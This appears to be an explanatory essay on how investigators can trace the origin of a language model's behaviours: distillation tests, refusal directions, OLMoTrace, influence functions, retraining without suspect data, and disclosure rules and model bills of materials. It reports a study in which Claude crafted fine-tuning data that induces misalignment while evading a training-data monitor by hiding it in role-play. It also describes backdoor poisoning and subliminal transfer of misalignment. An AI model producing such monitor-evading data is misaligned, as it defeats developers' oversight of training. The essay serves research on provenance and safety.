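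Account records, by contrast, can show that a company obtained millions of answers, but not what it did with them. It may have used some to compare Claude with its own model, or to get work done. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. Someone has to test a particular model to show that the answers were used to train it.

Anthropic is in a good position to do this with Kimi K3, because it could have both the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts and Moonshot's public weights. It could give each original prompt to the same version of Claude nine more times, with the same settings, and calculate the probability that Kimi K3 gives to each of the ten answers. If Moonshot never trained on the original answers, each one is a random draw like the other nine, and the original should get the highest probability for about 10% of prompts. Over a million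 separate prompts, the standard error would be 0.03 percentage points, so even a rate of 10.2% would be strong evidence that Kimi K3 had learned from those exact answers.

This test would be far more convincing than a general resemblance to Claude, because training on other text by Claude would not make a model favour the answers Anthropic had sent over the nine new ones. It would not show whether Moonshot controlled the accounts or bought the answers from whoever did.

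The dispute has since extended to newer models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers reports from October that the two companies had trained on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. OpenAI could check any model with public weights in the same way, if it kept those outputs.

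## What evidence can establish the origin of a behaviour

Even if Anthropic proved that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, it would not know which of Kimi K3's behaviours came from those answers. Data caused a behaviour if leaving the data out of training would have weakened or prevented that behaviour. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples changed an output, and by how much.

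Mistral's Large 4 refused in Chinese to write tributes for the Tiananmen anniversary. The refusals may come from Chinese web pages in the pretraining text, or from fine-tuning examples that a Chinese model generated. More output tests would probably not settle which, but someone with the weights, the training data or the developer's records could find out more.

### Inspecting the weights

Anyone with the weights can look for the part of the network that produces a behaviour. A common method for studying refusals, for instance, is to run the model on prompts that it refuses and on similar prompts that it answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. If removing that direction stops the refusals and adding it causes them, the refusals depend on it.

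Inspecting a model's internals can reveal changes that output tests miss. The toxic-character feature that Wang and colleagues found was already active when 5% of the data was bad, but misaligned answers appeared only somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Evidence from a model's training and internals can also help explain why a behaviour took the form it did. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) isolated an internal representation of general misalignment and found a separate one for misbehaving only in the narrow way the training data showed. Models could learn the narrow version if the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The general version fitted the training data better, was harder to disrupt, and had more influence on how the model handled ordinary pretraining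 text. The bad examples therefore set off the misbehaviour, but much of its breadth probably came from what the model had already learned.

Finding an internal direction does not show which documents produced it. Inspecting Large 4 might show that one mechanism handles all its political refusals in Chinese, but both explanations would still fit. If Mistral also released the base model, an investigator could check whether the same mechanism was there before fine-tuning, which would at least suggest which stage of training to investigate.

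### Matching the wording of an output

Investigators with the training data can search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's fully open OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. Find the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.
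2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely their wording matches the whole prompt and answer.

The tool is fast because its makers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. It processes an answer of average length in about 4.5 seconds.

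A match is much firmer evidence than a membership test, because the investigator can read the matching document. But it shows only that the developer trained the model on those words. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem by calculating, among other steps, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found that line in the fine-tuning data. The formula is standard, so OLMo might well have produced the same line without that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it.

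The tool merges overlapping stretches of matching text before highlighting them, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged passage may not appear as a whole in any document. Anyone accusing a developer of copying should check the documents themselves.

Exact matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints, on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name breaks the passage into short pieces that many other programs share.

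The part of an answer that most needs explaining may be too short to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. This is partly because decisions are shorter than the reasoning behind them. But Large 4's refusals raise the same problem, since a sentence such as "I can't help with that" would match a vast number of documents unrelated to Tiananmen.

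### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate cause and effect without retraining the model. Suppose a developer trained a model on N examples by minimising the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts them. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, give the standard approximation for the new weights:

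new weights ≈ θ − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ is the model's trained weights and L(z) is its loss on the example z. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian H describes how the average loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

An investigator usually cares about an output rather than the weights. Let m be the log-probability of a particular refusal. Removing the example is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so by the chain rule

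change in m without z ≈ (1/N) × ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇m shows how m changes as each weight changes, and ᵀ means that the calculation multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A negative result means that the refusal would be less likely without the example.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model. With 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries. A common approximation called K-FAC ignores interactions between different weight matrices and replaces each matrix's part of H with a product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, this cuts the number of entries from about 4.5 million billion to 285 million.

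The formula also assumes that the change is small and that training had settled at a minimum. Quinzan and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by Basu and colleagues, who argued that the approximation breaks down in deep networks. They also cite a reply by Bae and colleagues, who argued that the formula usefully approximates how the finished model would respond to an example while staying close to its current predictions. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but an investigator who wants to know where a behaviour came from needs to know what would have happened if the developer had trained without the example from the start.

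Influence functions can also miss the documents that caused a behaviour. Researchers have applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but reduced the computation partly by shortlisting documents that share words with the output. Such a shortlist would leave out the number lists that carry a trait in subliminal learning. Duplicates can also hide a cause. If 100 websites carried the same false claim, removing any one copy would change almost nothing, so each copy could get a score near zero even though together they taught the model the claim.

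Quinzan and colleagues used the method to detect unusual prompts. On three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, their test distinguished batches containing malicious prompts from harmless batches with an AUROC of up to 0.98. They did not check whether the method identifies the training examples behind an answer. They also did not have the models' training data, and estimated H from a public collection of code. Public code is an adequate substitute for detecting unusual prompts, but an investigator cannot score a training document without having it.

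A researcher can test the accuracy of attribution by removing the training examples with the highest scores, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For comparison, the researcher should also retrain the model with the same number of random examples removed instead. Retraining is expensive, but a researcher who can afford it can test the suspect data directly.

### Training again without the suspect data

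Retraining gives the strongest evidence because it provides the missing comparison, a model that differs only in the data under suspicion. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text on dangerous biology.

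The filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. In the gentler version, a small language model then reviewed the removed documents and put the harmless ones back. The researchers could use either version for the main pretraining and for a shorter final stage with more scientific text.

Scores are percentages, and guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. In the completion test, the researchers do not show the model the list of options, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability. MMLU is a broad set of exam questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

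| Filter in main pretraining / final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Blocklist / blocklist and review | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Blocklist and review / both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Blocklist and review / blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

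Filtering lowered the completion scores to about the level of guessing, with little effect on MMLU. To check whether the filter had merely removed practice at multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap of almost ten points remained.

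The knowledge also seems to have been missing rather than hidden. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers they had removed, and the models learned the material far less readily than models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

This is good evidence that the filtered-out documents together gave the unfiltered model its extra knowledge, but it does not show which of them mattered. The blocklist alone removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Narrowing down the cause would take more training runs.

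### Why one comparison is not enough

Two models trained on the same data can still differ, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the data. In the LAMBADA column, one filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model, a gap about as large as the fall in the multiple-choice biology scores. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have made the model that much better at finishing stories. Random differences between training runs, or in how the researchers ran the test, are a more likely explanation. Elsewhere, the paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9%.

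The biology result is more convincing because all four filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one and close to each other. But the paper lists only one model for each filter setting, and the error bars come from repeating attacks on the same models, so they do not measure how much the results would differ with a second training run.

If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of s, and a researcher trains k models with the suspect data and k without it, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' mean scores is s × √(2/k). If s is 2 points, training one model of each kind gives a standard error of 2.8 points, too large to confirm a 4-point effect. Training four of each would halve it to 1.4 points.

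Repeating training runs is expensive. Each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and a $476,000 contract covered all their pretraining runs. Computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 280 times as much computation per run as one of theirs.

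Testing the effect of fine-tuning data takes far less computing than testing the effect of pretraining data. Mistral could fine-tune its own base model several times without any examples generated by other companies' models, and count the refusals each time. If they nearly disappeared every time, Mistral could conclude that those examples had caused most of the refusals.

If the refusals persisted without the fine-tuning examples, those examples could still be a cause. The Chinese web pages and the fine-tuning examples might each be enough to produce the refusals, in which case Mistral would have to remove both to see a change. This problem may be common with habits and attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering worked for scientific knowledge, but that in other studies filtering toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set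 of documents, while a general tendency does not depend on precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked less well for niche scientific topics than for whole fields.

An outsider without the training data can add suspicious material to a fully open model and see whether the behaviour appears. Research on emergent misalignment works this way. Such experiments show that the material can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the model under investigation.

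### Training data that looks harmless

Someone with all the data still has to decide what to leave out, and reading the data may not help them decide. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic. The researchers asked Claude for fine-tuning examples that would cause misalignment in a small research model but get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

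The game favoured the attacker by allowing unlimited practice against the defender's monitor, which an attacker would not normally have. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also say that the monitor is only one of several defences at Anthropic. But a buyer who receives a developer's data with a clean screening report should not conclude that the data is safe. Data can also be harmful without containing anything that looks suspicious. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that misalignment can pass between models through unrelated data.

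An investigator who cannot recognise the harmful examples could search for them by retraining the model without half of the fine-tuning data and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The investigator would then split the half responsible for the behaviour and repeat the test. If one of 1,000 batches is responsible, this takes about ten rounds.

The search works badly when batches act together. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, Qwen answered Michael in German only when the training data contained both the poisoned lists and a large number of clean ones. Leaving out the clean lists would have stopped the German answers, and the investigator might have blamed those lists. They were one cause, because the behaviour needed both kinds of list, but identifying them would have done little to show who planted the behaviour.

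### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can rarely run these tests on a commercial model, so they depend on what the developer says about its data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content, although it exempts open-source models from some other documentation requirements. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

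The Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% of those the developer scraped. A newspaper could use this information to check whether a developer had used its site, but it is much less useful for explaining a behaviour. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments could sit on a website too small to be listed. For Large 4, a summary might confirm that the pretraining text included Chinese news sites, but most people would already expect that.

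Campaigners for open-source software have argued over whether an "open source" model should come with its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, decided in 2024 to require detailed information about the data instead of the data itself. One contributor to the Initiative's forum defended this decision on copyright grounds. EU law allows developers to copy many protected works for training but not to republish them, so a rule requiring the full dataset would prevent open-source developers from using material that their closed competitors could use legally.

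Another contributor, a long-standing member of the Debian software project, thought the answer depended on what people wanted to do. Someone who wants to modify a model mainly needs the weights, while a researcher who wants to understand it has more reason to insist on data. He also said that Debian treats source code as possibly incomplete if the original author has things that nobody else has, a test that most open-weight models would fail.

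Someone who wants to trace a behaviour needs the training data itself. With a precise enough description of the data, a skilled team could collect similar text and train a similar model, but they could not search the original text for a phrase or remove the document that caused a problem. Copyright is still a good reason not to force every developer to publish everything.

### Following the chain of models

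A model bill of materials lists the datasets and earlier models used to build a model, with their versions and licences. Software companies already keep such lists for code, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. For Large 4, the most useful entry would name any model that wrote or selected fine-tuning examples.

Even an honest developer may struggle to complete the list. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system in which an AI agent reads a model's reports, model cards and code, records every dataset and model they mention, then repeats the process for each one. From four unusually well-documented releases, it recovered 1,060 dependencies that passed a check against the cited documents: 613 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, 305 for Olmo 3, 98 for SmolLM3 and 44 for DR Tulu. The best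 general-purpose system tested found 314. Another AI model did the checking, so some errors may remain.

Some dependency chains ran through eight steps, and in several cases the developers had not known about a dependency. DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but the appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 used a maths dataset selected by a small classifier that had been trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Llama's licence restricts the use of the model's outputs to improve other models, though it is unclear whether it covers a case this indirect.

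Comparing weights would reveal few of these links. In a wider count of 1,654 dependencies, only 28 involved one model inheriting another's weights, while 350 involved tasks such as generating, filtering or rewriting training data. Developers used another 463 only outside training, for purposes such as evaluation.

The documents also show a possible source of inflated test scores. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, then reported the model's score on that benchmark as a headline result. For another Nemotron model, NVIDIA removed training examples that came from any code repository in the benchmark.

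ModSleuth finds only what developers have written down. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer disclosed little, so a buyer who counted dependencies would penalise the most open companies. A dependency also only suggests where a behaviour might have come from. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B to judge some of its reinforcement-learning answers, so it is reasonable to check whether Olmo 3 shares Qwen's political habits. If it did, the developers would still have to retrain Olmo 3 with a different judge to show that Qwen was the cause.

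### Secrecy and who can check

Developers have several reasons to keep training data private. Publishing it could break copyright law or give rights holders evidence for a lawsuit. The data may contain personal information, which Liu and colleagues admit their search tool could make easier to find. A well-chosen dataset is also a competitive advantage, and rivals could copy it if it were public. Sometimes developers withhold data to protect the public. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and much of their data, but held back the dangerous biology text.

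These are stronger reasons for withholding the data than for refusing to answer questions about it. A company choosing a customer-service model needs to know which models generated the fine-tuning examples, whether the developer trained on the benchmarks it advertises, and what the developer filtered out. The company does not need to read trillions of tokens to learn this, and the answers would not reveal anyone's medical records. They might reveal that the developer had copied a competitor, but that reason for secrecy deserves less sympathy.

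For anything more sensitive, an independent assessor could run searches or retraining experiments on the developer's computers and publish only the results. In July 2026 the safety research company Apollo Research called for third-party assessments of training runs in an essay cited by *Alignment Forecasting* (2026).

Buyers can check some claims themselves by comparing a developer's paper with its code, as ModSleuth does. If the developer also discloses the order in which it used some documents, anyone with the weights can use Kuditipudi and colleagues' test to confirm that the model trained on them in that order.

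Checking that a developer's list of training datasets is complete is much harder than checking the items on it. A developer could leave out one dataset, bought from a reseller of Claude conversations, and describe the rest accurately, and every item on the list would pass. To detect the omission, an assessor would need the training logs, the stored data, and some assurance that both belong to the model on sale. That assurance is easiest to get during training.
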